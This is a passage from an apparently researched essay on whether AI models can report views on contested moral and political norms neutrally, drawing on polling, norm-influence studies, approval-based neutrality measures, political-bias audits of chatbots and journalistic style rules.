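The experiment lacked a group that received no note, which is a serious weakness. A household that uses unusually little electricity in one fortnight will tend to use more in the next, with or without a note. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce the same pattern. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reports two follow-up studies that gave students messages about how much fruit or unhealthy food their peers ate. Both had control groups, and neither found any effect of the messages.

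Regression to the mean can't explain why the happy face made a difference, because the households that received it should have drifted upwards too. But the gap of 0.65 kilowatt-hours between the two groups of light users could have been due to chance, judging by the published test statistics. It widened to 0.88 over the following three weeks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Later trials were much larger and had proper controls. The company Opower sends households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) put the average savings at 2 to 5 per cent across more than 100 programmes. These reports combined the comparison with a mark of approval, so they don't isolate the effect of the comparison alone. Electricity use rose among some conservative households, those that were heavy users and neither gave to environmental groups nor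 paid for renewable power. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these people saw saving energy as another group's norm and wanted to distance themselves from it. Reporting the distribution of views on a contested norm could easily have the same effect, because views on many such norms closely follow party lines.

### Polls and opinions

Electricity use is a habit, and hardly anyone regards the neighbourhood average as a moral claim. Polls on policy are closer to what a model would report. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, for more free trade agreements and for public funding of elections. Later in the survey, each person saw a figure for national support, drawn at random from between 20 and 80 per cent, and answered again.

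Increasing the stated support for a policy from 20 to 80 per cent raised people's own support by about 8 points. A more realistic difference of 20 points would raise it by about 2.7. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, where opinions didn't follow party lines, and was not statistically significant for either of the other policies. The effect also depended on how sure people were. By the paper's estimates, someone who began in the middle would move about 19 points across the full range of figures, while someone already certain would not move at all.

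A larger study in Norway, *Do Polls Influence Opinions?* (Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2017), found that seeing a poll had no significant effect on overall opinion in any round of the experiment. It asked 4,582 people about admitting more Syrian refugees and making measles vaccination compulsory. To test whether the effect of polls could build up from one poll to the next, it showed one group the answers of an earlier group, showed the next group that group's answers, and so on, while control groups saw no figures. Seeing the poll did reduce the number of people who answered "neither agree nor disagree" by a quarter or more, so it may have led people to take a side without favouring either one.

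The closest study to this question is Farjam and Loxbo (2024), *Social conformity or attitude persistence?*, in which participants gave money to organisations on opposing sides of seven of the most contentious issues in American politics. Seeing polls led ideological moderates to switch from the minority position to the majority one, while people at the extremes mostly kept their views. Polls also made people with minority views less willing to act on them. If the same holds for chatbots, a chatbot that accurately reported public opinion on abortion or same-sex marriage would tend to strengthen whichever side was already ahead.

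### Norms can change before opinions do

Under Bicchieri's definition, a social norm depends on what people believe others do and approve of. A report on the distribution of views informs those beliefs, so it can change a norm even if every reader's private opinion stays the same. Asking only whether readers change their own minds may therefore miss part of the report's effect.

For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people five times around the *Obergefell* ruling of June 2015. After the ruling, people thought public support for same-sex marriage was higher than before, but their own attitudes had not changed. One of the researchers writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* that both liberals and conservatives revised their estimates of public support.

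The researchers also ran an experiment before the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. More than 1,600 people read an article about the case, one version of which predicted a decision in favour of same-sex marriage. That version raised readers' estimates of public support and, unlike the real ruling, also made their own attitudes more favourable. A court ruling carries authority that a poll does not, so the experiment can't show how large an effect reporting a percentage would have. It does show that perceived norms can change quickly on an issue where most people have already made up their minds.

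Correcting a mistaken belief can also change what people do. In the experiment by Bursztyn and two colleagues on Saudi men's views of women working outside the home, some participants learned how many other men approved. Of these men, 32 per cent then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the men who had not learned this. The information was true, but it still helped one side of an argument about women's work.

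### Chatbots as a source of social pressure

Experiments with chatbots have mostly tested deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, using eight strategies. One was to show that other people, especially similar or important people, agreed with the position. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. No other strategy beat the plain instruction by more than 1.4 points on average, so appealing to other people's agreement helped modestly at most.

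Groups of chatbots may exert more pressure. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) compared chatbots presented as members of the participant's own group with chatbots presented as outsiders. Participants who met the in-group chatbots thought donating to charity was more common and more widely approved, and they reported more peer pressure, even though these impressions weren't based on real donors.

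Neither experiment tested a chatbot that only stated a poll result, so the size of that effect is unknown. Asking users whether a figure influenced them would not reliably reveal it. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) surveyed 810 Californians. Respondents' beliefs about what other people did predicted their energy saving better than any other belief measured, yet they rated those beliefs as the least important reason for saving energy.

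Defenders of distribution reports have a good reply, which is that readers already have some idea of what others think. In a follow-up to their experiment, Rothschild and Malhotra found that people's guesses about public support typically varied by about 19 points either side of the average guess. Readers who don't see a survey figure are still influenced by their own guesses about what others think, which are often wrong.

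Influence also need not be improper. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing chatbots' effect on people's views with that of deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss an issue at length after receiving balanced information. Across 4,088 conversations with six models, changes in opinion correlated with those from earlier deliberative polls. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the conversations did. A developer could use the same comparison for distribution reports. If reading a percentage changed people's views much as informed discussion did, the effect would be easier to defend than if it merely moved them towards the more common view.

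Whether reporting the distribution of views is neutral depends partly on presentation. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise cognitive bias in news, counts citing a poll as a bandwagon appeal only if the writer frames the figure so that disagreeing with the majority looks unreasonable. "Millions of parents have already switched" qualifies, while a survey result with a note about its sample does not. This is a sensible rule for a model to follow, but careful wording does not remove a poll's influence on readers. Krause and Gahn argue in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?* that even reporting margins of error can alter how people vote.

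### A percentage is not a reason

If a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong and a model replies that 68 per cent of adults want it legalised, the model has answered a different question. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals moved from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. We need a further premise to get from a survey result to a conclusion about what a doctor ought to do.

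One possible reason to give weight to majority opinion is that large numbers of people are likely to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 16 per cent of the time. Somebody who thinks most Britons are confused about the value of life will assume the second case, and the survey can't prove them wrong. The proof also assumes that voters judge independently, whereas people take many of their moral views from parents, churches and friends.

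Another possible justification is that the majority is entitled to decide. That has some force for laws but much less for rights. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that simple surveys or weighted votes cannot justify conclusions that curtail fundamental rights, and that which arguments people considered matters more than how many people took part. Opponents of assisted dying could appeal to this principle on behalf of vulnerable patients, and supporters on behalf of patients who want to die.

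Some norms depend on what people think. Whether a host should warn guests about a camera in the living room depends largely on what guests expect, so a survey of guests would nearly settle the question. Much of etiquette works this way. A percentage is therefore a useful answer to a question about manners but a poor answer to one about killing, and a model that answers both in the same format obscures this difference.

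Reporting the distribution of views can seem to answer the moral question even when the model doesn't claim to answer it. As the philosopher Paul Grice observed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), people normally assume that an answer is relevant to what they asked. If a user asks "Is it wrong?" and the model replies only "68 per cent support it", the user may reasonably infer that the figure is meant to bear on whether it is wrong. The model can prevent this by adding that the survey measures opinion and doesn't settle the question. The user then knows what the figure means but still has no help with the decision that may have prompted the question.

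### Equal space and proportional space

A model that adds arguments to the figures has to decide how much space to give each side. Journalists face the same problem. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, though climate scientists largely agreed on the first. By following their profession's rule of balance, reporters gave readers a false picture of the science. Coverage has since improved. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined climate articles from newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019 and judged about 90 per cent accurate.

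Stating the true shares may not be enough to give readers an accurate sense of how opinion is divided. Derek Koehler (2016) gave people a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts, even though they had seen the same count. A model that reports a 90 to 10 split and then gives one paragraph to each side could have the same effect.

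Climate change differs from a contested norm because scientists can test whether humans are warming the planet. An answer about a norm could divide its space by how many people hold each view or by how strong the reasons for each view are, and the two methods can give very different results. About one American in twenty is vegetarian or vegan, so strict proportion would give their view 15 words in a 300-word answer about eating meat, barely enough to mention that animals suffer. Professional philosophers are almost evenly split, so dividing the same answer according to their views would give the vegetarian and vegan side nearly half.

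Giving views space in proportion to their support also does the most harm to minorities that later turn out to have had a good case. In 1958, Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A 300-word proportional answer that year would have given 12 words to a view that 94 per cent of Americans held by 2021. Bao and colleagues make a related complaint about how developers test models today, which is that an answer that satisfies the majority can consistently fail a minority community, and a good average score will hide the failure.

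Wikipedia's rule on due weight is the most fully developed attempt to deal with this. Editors must cover significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, and the rule explicitly excludes their popularity among the general public. Views held by tiny minorities may be left out of general articles. For instance, the article on the Earth doesn't discuss the flat-Earth theory, though a separate article can cover it at length.

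Counting sources instead of people would help the vegetarian, because moral philosophers have published a great deal about animals, but it could hurt a believer whose tradition teaches mainly through sermons and family life. It would also shift the argument to which sources are reliable, a question that Wikipedia's editors dispute constantly and that divides Americans by party. A developer who follows Wikipedia would be choosing published writers as the reference population, which is defensible for presenting arguments but wrong for reporting what the public thinks. A model can handle these separately by giving the public's views as percentages and giving each serious argument as much space as readers need to understand it.

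### People who think the norm is simply true

A Catholic who believes that God forbids assisting a death may think that a table of percentages misrepresents the subject. When someone asks whether arsenic is safe to eat, we tell them it is poisonous, not what share of the public thinks so. A model that answers a moral question with shares of opinion can give the impression that morality is a matter of taste.

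Breaking the figures down by religion or age can make this worse. "Weekly worshippers are mostly opposed" suggests that people oppose assisted dying because they go to church, and omits any reasons they might have. Mackie explained moral beliefs in the same way, as products of people's ways of life, to cast doubt on objective moral truth. Readers who see such a breakdown may come to accept his conclusion without having considered his argument.

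People can also object for reasons unrelated to religion. A married gay couple may be just as offended to see the legitimacy of their marriage reported as 65 per cent support. Someone who believes in universal human rights will object to a poll being used to answer whether torture is wrong. Wikipedia goes further than most AI developers would in reporting views instead of making moral judgments. Its guidance tells editors to report who has condemned genocide, not to write that genocide is evil. OpenAI, by contrast, wants its models to say plainly that genocide is wrong.

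Careful wording can meet much of this objection. A model can include a sentence explaining that disagreement does not show that there is no truth. It can also give the Catholic position in Catholic terms, as a claim about what God forbids and why, and describe how views vary with age and upbringing among secular people as well as believers. Some believers will still think that setting a divine command beside its denial is disrespectful. A model could satisfy them only by affirming the command, which would be far less acceptable to everyone else.

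### Which kind of neutrality, and compared with what?

The table shows which objections count against neutrality of aim and which count against neutrality of effect.

| Objection | Neutrality of aim | Neutrality of effect | A newspaper or encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chooses whom to count | Fails if the choice is meant to help a side | Usually fails | Equally exposed |
| Figures influence readers | Survives, unless influence is the purpose | Probably fails, by an unknown amount | Equally exposed |
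| A share is no reason | Survives | Fails if readers treat the share as an answer | Less exposed |
| Space misrepresents numbers or reasons | Survives, if the rule is the same for every side | Fails under either rule | Equally exposed |
| Truth appears as opinion | Survives | Fails if readers become less sure of their beliefs | Equally exposed |

Reporting the distribution of views can be neutral in aim if the developer sets the rules for reporting without considering whom they favour. On a contested norm, the report is very unlikely to be neutral in effect, but the same is true of a poll printed in a newspaper. It would be odd to require neutral effects only of models, and silence would fail that requirement too, because it leaves people's mistaken guesses about others' views uncorrected.

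The third objection applies more strongly to a model because users can ask it what they should do, whereas readers seldom ask a newspaper and an encyclopedia cannot answer. If a user asks whether they should help their mother to die, a reply consisting only of survey results is evasive in a way that the same figures in an article are not.

A model's reports are also harder for other people to check than a newspaper's or Wikipedia's. Anyone can read a newspaper's account of a poll and complain about it, or compare it with a rival's. Wikipedia keeps the history of every article, along with the editors' arguments over how much weight each view deserves. A chatbot's answer is usually seen by only one person. If a chatbot gave national figures to one user and figures for weekly worshippers to another, both reports could be accurate, and neither user would know that the other had seen something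 different.

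## What other answers can a model give, and which do opposing sides accept as fair?

Besides giving survey figures, a model can decline the question, set out the arguments, take a side and admit it, or take whichever side the user is on. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) list these options and a few others, eight in all. They call them "approximations" of political neutrality because they think no model can achieve true neutrality, which they define as favouring no political viewpoint over another.

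### Why full neutrality may be impossible

The philosophical part of the argument is that every answer to a political question takes a position, even one halfway between left and right, since that is the position moderates hold. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people rank below other values. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and outsiders can't see its maker's intentions.

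Models can pick up the leanings of the writers and raters they learn from. They also choose words partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average will still give some users one-sided answers.

Most of these points count against neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already called impracticable. The point about intentions is weaker, since a developer can have neutral reasons that outsiders cannot verify. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who share the values behind it. Following Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so one model can be more neutral than another even if neither is completely neutral.

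### Eight approximations

| Approximation | What happens when someone asks about assisted dying | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to discuss it | The user learns nothing, perhaps not even their legal rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts, such as the present law | The question goes unanswered, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and the answer gets long |
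| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer can still sway the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The model gives every user the same answer | The answer ignores the user's circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | The model takes the user's side | The user hears less from opponents |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
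| Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer models with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers, and some models may spread falsehoods |

Fisher and colleagues rated each option on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none did well on all five. Treating all users alike came closest, falling short only on control. That rating is generous, because a model could treat all users alike by telling every one of them that assisted dying is murder.

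Refusal is neutral only if the model refuses both sides. A model that writes a speech in favour of assisted dying but declines to write one against it has taken a side, even if it seems cautious. Labelling a model's lean is more honest but doesn't remove the lean. University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment by Fisher and others in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from different versions of ChatGPT. People in both parties tended to move towards the lean of the version they used. Fisher and colleagues note that even people who know about a model's bias can be susceptible to it. They still propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings and their likely sources, but they leave open who should write it.

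The idea of relying on a variety of models comes from the "marketplace of ideas", a respected theory that good ideas win when many compete. So far, models have offered little variety. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six models for the Washington Post, including Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as having Christian values and conservative principles. Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Even real variety might not reassure people. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that competing models could become either a healthy source of different, informed views or a media system controlled by billionaires.

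Fisher and colleagues also checked which of these options models used. GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3 per cent of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8 per cent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a plain answer. These models are now old, and GPT-4o itself labelled the answers. Human checks of a small sample showed 75 per cent agreement with its labels. Still, the result for Claude illustrates how a model that presents several views on contested norms can do the same on settled ones.

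### Counting the views in an answer

A model can set out every reasonable view, which is called Overton pluralism. Researchers have begun to measure how well models do this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes software that measures coverage by matching the views in an answer one to one with those on a reference list, so an answer can't score twice by making the same point in different words.

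They then trained small models with rewards for coverage and for avoiding repetition. On a separate test of whether answers supported the reference views, one model averaged 27 out of 100 when instructed to cover several perspectives and 47 after training. However, the reference views come from a dataset that a machine wrote and people only reviewed, so a view the machine left out doesn't count as missing.

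*POW* (2025) uses a different measure, the range of positions a model will adopt at all. It used a political quiz to draw out the most extreme positions that 28 models would adopt. This is closer to a test of steerability, since a model might argue for almost anything on request and still give only one view by default.

Covering more views does not necessarily make an answer look more neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that OvertonScore, another measure of coverage, had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. One possible reason is that an issue may have four distinct arguments on one side and one on the other, so an answer listing all five looks lopsided.

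### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposed letting the opposing sides judge. For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval of the answer on each side, from 0 to 1. First, discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that one side likes the other answer more and the other side likes it at least as much. The answers left over form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Then choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides:

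neutral answer = the y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

They call this the point of maximum equal approval. To look for it, they chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control, immigration and school vouchers. They sorted participants into two sides on each issue by their answers to a standard survey question, such as "Should abortion be legal?" The prompts were ten Reddit posts per issue, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models gave their default answers to every prompt. GPT 5.4 also wrote three other versions, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced version had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

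The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each read one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings from 29,736 readings. These are the average scores for "I approve of this AI response":

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
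| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answers' score of 0.68 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved. "Neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so the average rating was slightly below "agree".

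The two sides rated Grok's default answers as evenly as the balanced ones, but both liked the balanced ones better, so on these averages Grok's are ruled out at the first step. An answer that everyone dislikes equally is not neutral under this definition, and neither is a refusal that both sides find useless.

The balanced answer was the point of maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer was on more than three. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The results for single issues are less certain than the averages because each type of answer had only about 186 readings per issue, split between the two sides.

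When a balanced answer replaced one from their own side, people's approval fell by less than 10 per cent on average. But it fell by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion, and by 14 per cent among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin". Someone who thinks abortion is killing could object to a balanced answer for the same reason, with more at stake.

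On average, default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives. But most models' defaults pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok's defaults pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation and transgender athletes.

Opinions on many of the issues also did not follow a left-right divide. The single scale that best summarised participants' positions ran from liberal to conservative, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it, and many individuals took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. A developer who balances Democrats against Republicans on the death penalty may therefore be balancing the wrong groups.

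### Does approval show that an answer is neutral?

Another of the study's results raises a problem for its definition. Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, and their ratings fell by 2 per cent or less when a balanced answer replaced one that argued only for their own side. So people found an argument for their own view at least as fair as a balanced answer. All the ratings, including approval, fairness and trust, moved closely together, and Stray and colleagues describe what they captured as "ideologically-motivated approval". That seems right, and it is a good measure of whether people will accept an answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer treats them impartially.

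An answer that both sides accept equally might not be impartial if one side trusts AI less. If opponents of abortion rated every AI answer 0.1 lower, whatever it contained, a model would have to lean towards them to win equal approval. Both sides gave the balanced answers in this study almost equal scores on average, so any such difference in trust was probably small, but it might be larger in another country or a few years later.

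Stray and colleagues defend the definition by arguing, from research into mediation, that neutrality is meant to keep both sides trusting the same source, and that approval measures this trust. They accept that approval doesn't make an answer true. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that question to future work. Another limitation is that their issues are questions about policy. A Catholic who tolerates two paragraphs on what the law should be might be less forgiving of two paragraphs on whether killing is wrong.

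The method requires identifying the sides, and a small group may not count as one. For issues with more than two positions, Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, every like-minded group of at least n/k people should have its position represented. A group needs half the population to be guaranteed a place in an answer with two positions, and a fifth in an answer with five. Vegetarians and vegans, at about one American in twenty, would be guaranteed a place only in an answer with at least 20 positions, and the 4 per cent who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 only in one with at least 25.

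A minority that qualifies benefits from equal approval because its verdict counts as much as the majority's, but a group just below the threshold gets no such protection. A model can also leave out small groups when no rule excludes them. In a Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers, one of two parties came first in more than 56 per cent of cases, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). Some small parties, including the orthodox Protestant SGP, hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

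### Agreeing with the user

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "neutral" means different things to different people and that personalisation was the solution, Schaul reports. The approval figures give an idea of what a company could gain by matching its answers to each user. On average, an answer from a person's own side scored about 0.06 above a balanced one, and an answer from the opposing side scored about 0.21 below it. If the model guesses the user's side correctly with probability q, matching earns more approval than balance only when

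0.745q + 0.475(1 − q) > 0.685

which requires q to exceed about 0.78. Guessing from party would often fall short of that. By Gallup's 2026 figures, for example, a model that assumed every Republican opposed same-sex marriage would be right about 63 per cent of them at most. The threshold would be lower for issues like abortion, where balance costs more, and a user who states a view removes the guesswork.

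It is also unclear how much people want a model to agree with them. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, and Stray and colleagues found a mild form of the same preference. Hall told Schaul that people in his study preferred neutral answers even over answers that matched their party's views. The findings may differ because Hall's participants compared answers side by side, which makes a one-sided answer easy to spot, while Stray's read one answer at a time.

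A Financial Times analysis quoted by The Living Library found that chatbots drew users away from the most extreme positions rather than simply agreeing with them, even when the chatbots had information about their politics. Grok drew users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left. Users at either extreme might welcome this less than moderates would.

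### Why audits of political lean disagree

Hall's remarks draw on *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), for which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of models' answers. In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the left-wing slant that members of both parties saw, and the reduction was larger among Republicans.

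Schaul's test for the Washington Post in June 2026 used questions from the same research but limited answers to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

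In Sweden, by contrast, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) found no clear preference among six models for any of the eight parties in parliament. The study gave each model 77 writing tasks, such as essays and blog posts, on 107 proposals from the 2026 election campaign. It used neutral, positive and negative wordings, which produced 148,302 texts, and compared the models' positions with those of the parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) names Grok as the exception, because it differed on migration, crime and gender.

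| Audit | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues, perceived slant | Furthest left in May 2025 | Furthest left in a later round |
| Stray and colleagues, approval by side | Largest liberal lean | Almost even |
| Schaul, arguments in 30 words | Most one-sided, to the left | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but more left-leaning than right-leaning |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, Swedish writing tasks | Most often neutral | Most unlike the others |

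Different versions of the models account for some of this, but the tests also measured different things. Anthropic objected to the Post's 30-word limit, saying that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. A tight limit probably makes one-sided answers more common, but Gemini still fitted both sides into nearly all its answers.

Whether an answer seems partisan also depends on the country. GPT-5.5 endorsed a single-payer health system, which is a left-wing position in the United States but would hardly stand out in Sweden, where taxes already pay for most health care. The middle of Swedish politics is still a political position, as Fisher and colleagues would point out. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models. The differences between parties were not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the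 number of comparisons, but that does not show there was no lean. In neighbouring Denmark, a team used a quiz from the 2022 election and also asked chatbots whom to vote for. The chatbots favoured certain parties and stood at the centre or left of it, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

Every audit also needs a definition of neutral. Westwood and colleagues used public perception but warn that people may see a slant in plain facts. The Post counted an answer as balanced if it gave arguments from both sides, so Gemini got credit for arguing both for and against using the American military to conquer territory. Anyone who considers it settled that wars of conquest are wrong would call that a fault. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* relied on the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places people on two political scales, but Stray and colleagues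 object that nobody has shown that the midpoint of such a test is neutral.

OpenAI described its own test for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the test used about 500 prompts on about 100 topics, worded from five political standpoints. An AI grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, much as Stray's participants approved less of answers to charged posts. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. None of the five faults is the same as holding a left-wing position, so a model could improve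 on OpenAI's test without improving on the Post's.

An AI grader may also have a political lean. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The same models recognised far-left material 19.2 per cent of the time and far-right material only 2 per cent. But on the simpler task of sorting arguments into left and right, the AI model that the Post used for repeat tests agreed with the newspaper's reporter in 98 per cent of cases.

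### Equal help or one consistent view?

Anthropic tests even-handedness with pairs of prompts from opposing political sides, and a model does well if it helps both sides equally. This standard is still open to dispute. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was neutral in tone but didn't do what the user had asked.

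Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, used pairs too, but treated a model that argues both sides as badly aligned. They drew 114,745 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of development. An AI judge scores the two answers from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. If m is the average over all pairs, the final score is

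(m + 2) × 100 / 4

A model that always contradicts itself gets 0, and one that always keeps to a single view gets 100. Neutral answers count as consistent. Refusing one prompt in a pair counts as 50, and refusing both counts as 100. A model could therefore get 100 by never answering, so the researchers also report refusals.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19, and a base model scored 7. Claude refused about 7 per cent of prompts and answered about 24 per cent by saying it lacked information, so caution explains some of its lead but probably not all. The judge's scores are a little low at the top of the scale, since it gave 82 to pairs that the researchers had built to agree, while people gave them 99.

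A model that wrote an equally good essay for each side would pass Anthropic's test and do very badly on VAL-Bench. The models in the Swedish study mostly argued whichever side the instructions named, which would also count against them on VAL-Bench. Much of the conflict between the two tests comes from differences in what users ask for. A user who requests a debate speech wants help with an argument that isn't the model's own, and people don't assume that speechwriters believe what they draft. But a user who writes "Explain why you believe" is asking for the model's own view, and a model that professes opposite beliefs to two users has misled at least one of them.

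If one user wants the case for assisted dying and another wants the case against, the model can help both without contradicting itself by attributing each case to the people who make it. VAL-Bench would probably count that as neutral. An attributed case is less useful to a student who has to deliver a speech in the first person. The model can still write that speech and add a note outside the text identifying whose view it represents.

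## What can a model do when it must choose a word or take an action?

A model that writes a one-sided speech can add a note about whose view it is, but many tasks leave no room for one. A one-sentence summary of an abortion bill may need a noun for what the pregnant woman is carrying. A moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, has to choose one rule for the school handbook it is writing. Neither a balanced answer nor a set of percentages would complete these tasks.

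### "Fetus" or "unborn child"

News organisations have published their reasons for using or avoiding disputed words. NPR (2019), the American public radio network, tells its reporters to avoid "unborn" because, it says, the word implies a baby inside the woman, and "babies are not babies until they are born". It adds that anti-abortion groups use "baby" and "the unborn" as part of a strategy to shift the language.

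NPR was giving advice on a federal law called the Unborn Victims of Violence Act. Reporters can't change the law's name, but they can use "fetus" everywhere else, and so can a model summarising the law. But NPR's reason assumes that a fetus becomes a baby only at birth, which opponents of abortion deny.

The Associated Press gives reasons that either side can check. Scary Mommy's *Words Matter* quotes its advice to give the number of weeks instead of writing "late-term abortion", because obstetricians define late term as 41 weeks to 41 weeks and 6 days of pregnancy, when abortions don't happen. The AP also advises against "fetal heartbeat", partly because at six weeks the embryo is not yet a fetus and has only begun to form a rudimentary heart. By the same reasoning, "fetus" is the wrong word for early pregnancy.

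These reasons did not satisfy everyone. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Media Style Guide Pushes Abortion Propaganda Over Accurate Reporting* objects to replacing "heartbeat" with "cardiac activity". Some NPR listeners went further and argued that taking the emotion out of the debate takes the side of people who favour legal abortion, according to the public editor's column *Reviewing NPR's language for covering abortion*. They have a point, because a clinical word hides the most important fact for someone who thinks abortion kills a child. Words may also have legal effects. Abboud argues in a dissertation on the history of these terms that humanising language nudged American courts towards giving embryos and fetuses more rights.

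Probably no noun is neutral in effect, but "fetus" is less partisan than "unborn child." An opponent of abortion can write "fetus" without conceding anything, because on that view a fetus is a child, but a supporter of abortion rights who writes "unborn child" has conceded much of the other side's case. This is a reason to prefer "fetus" as a default, regardless of who is right about abortion.

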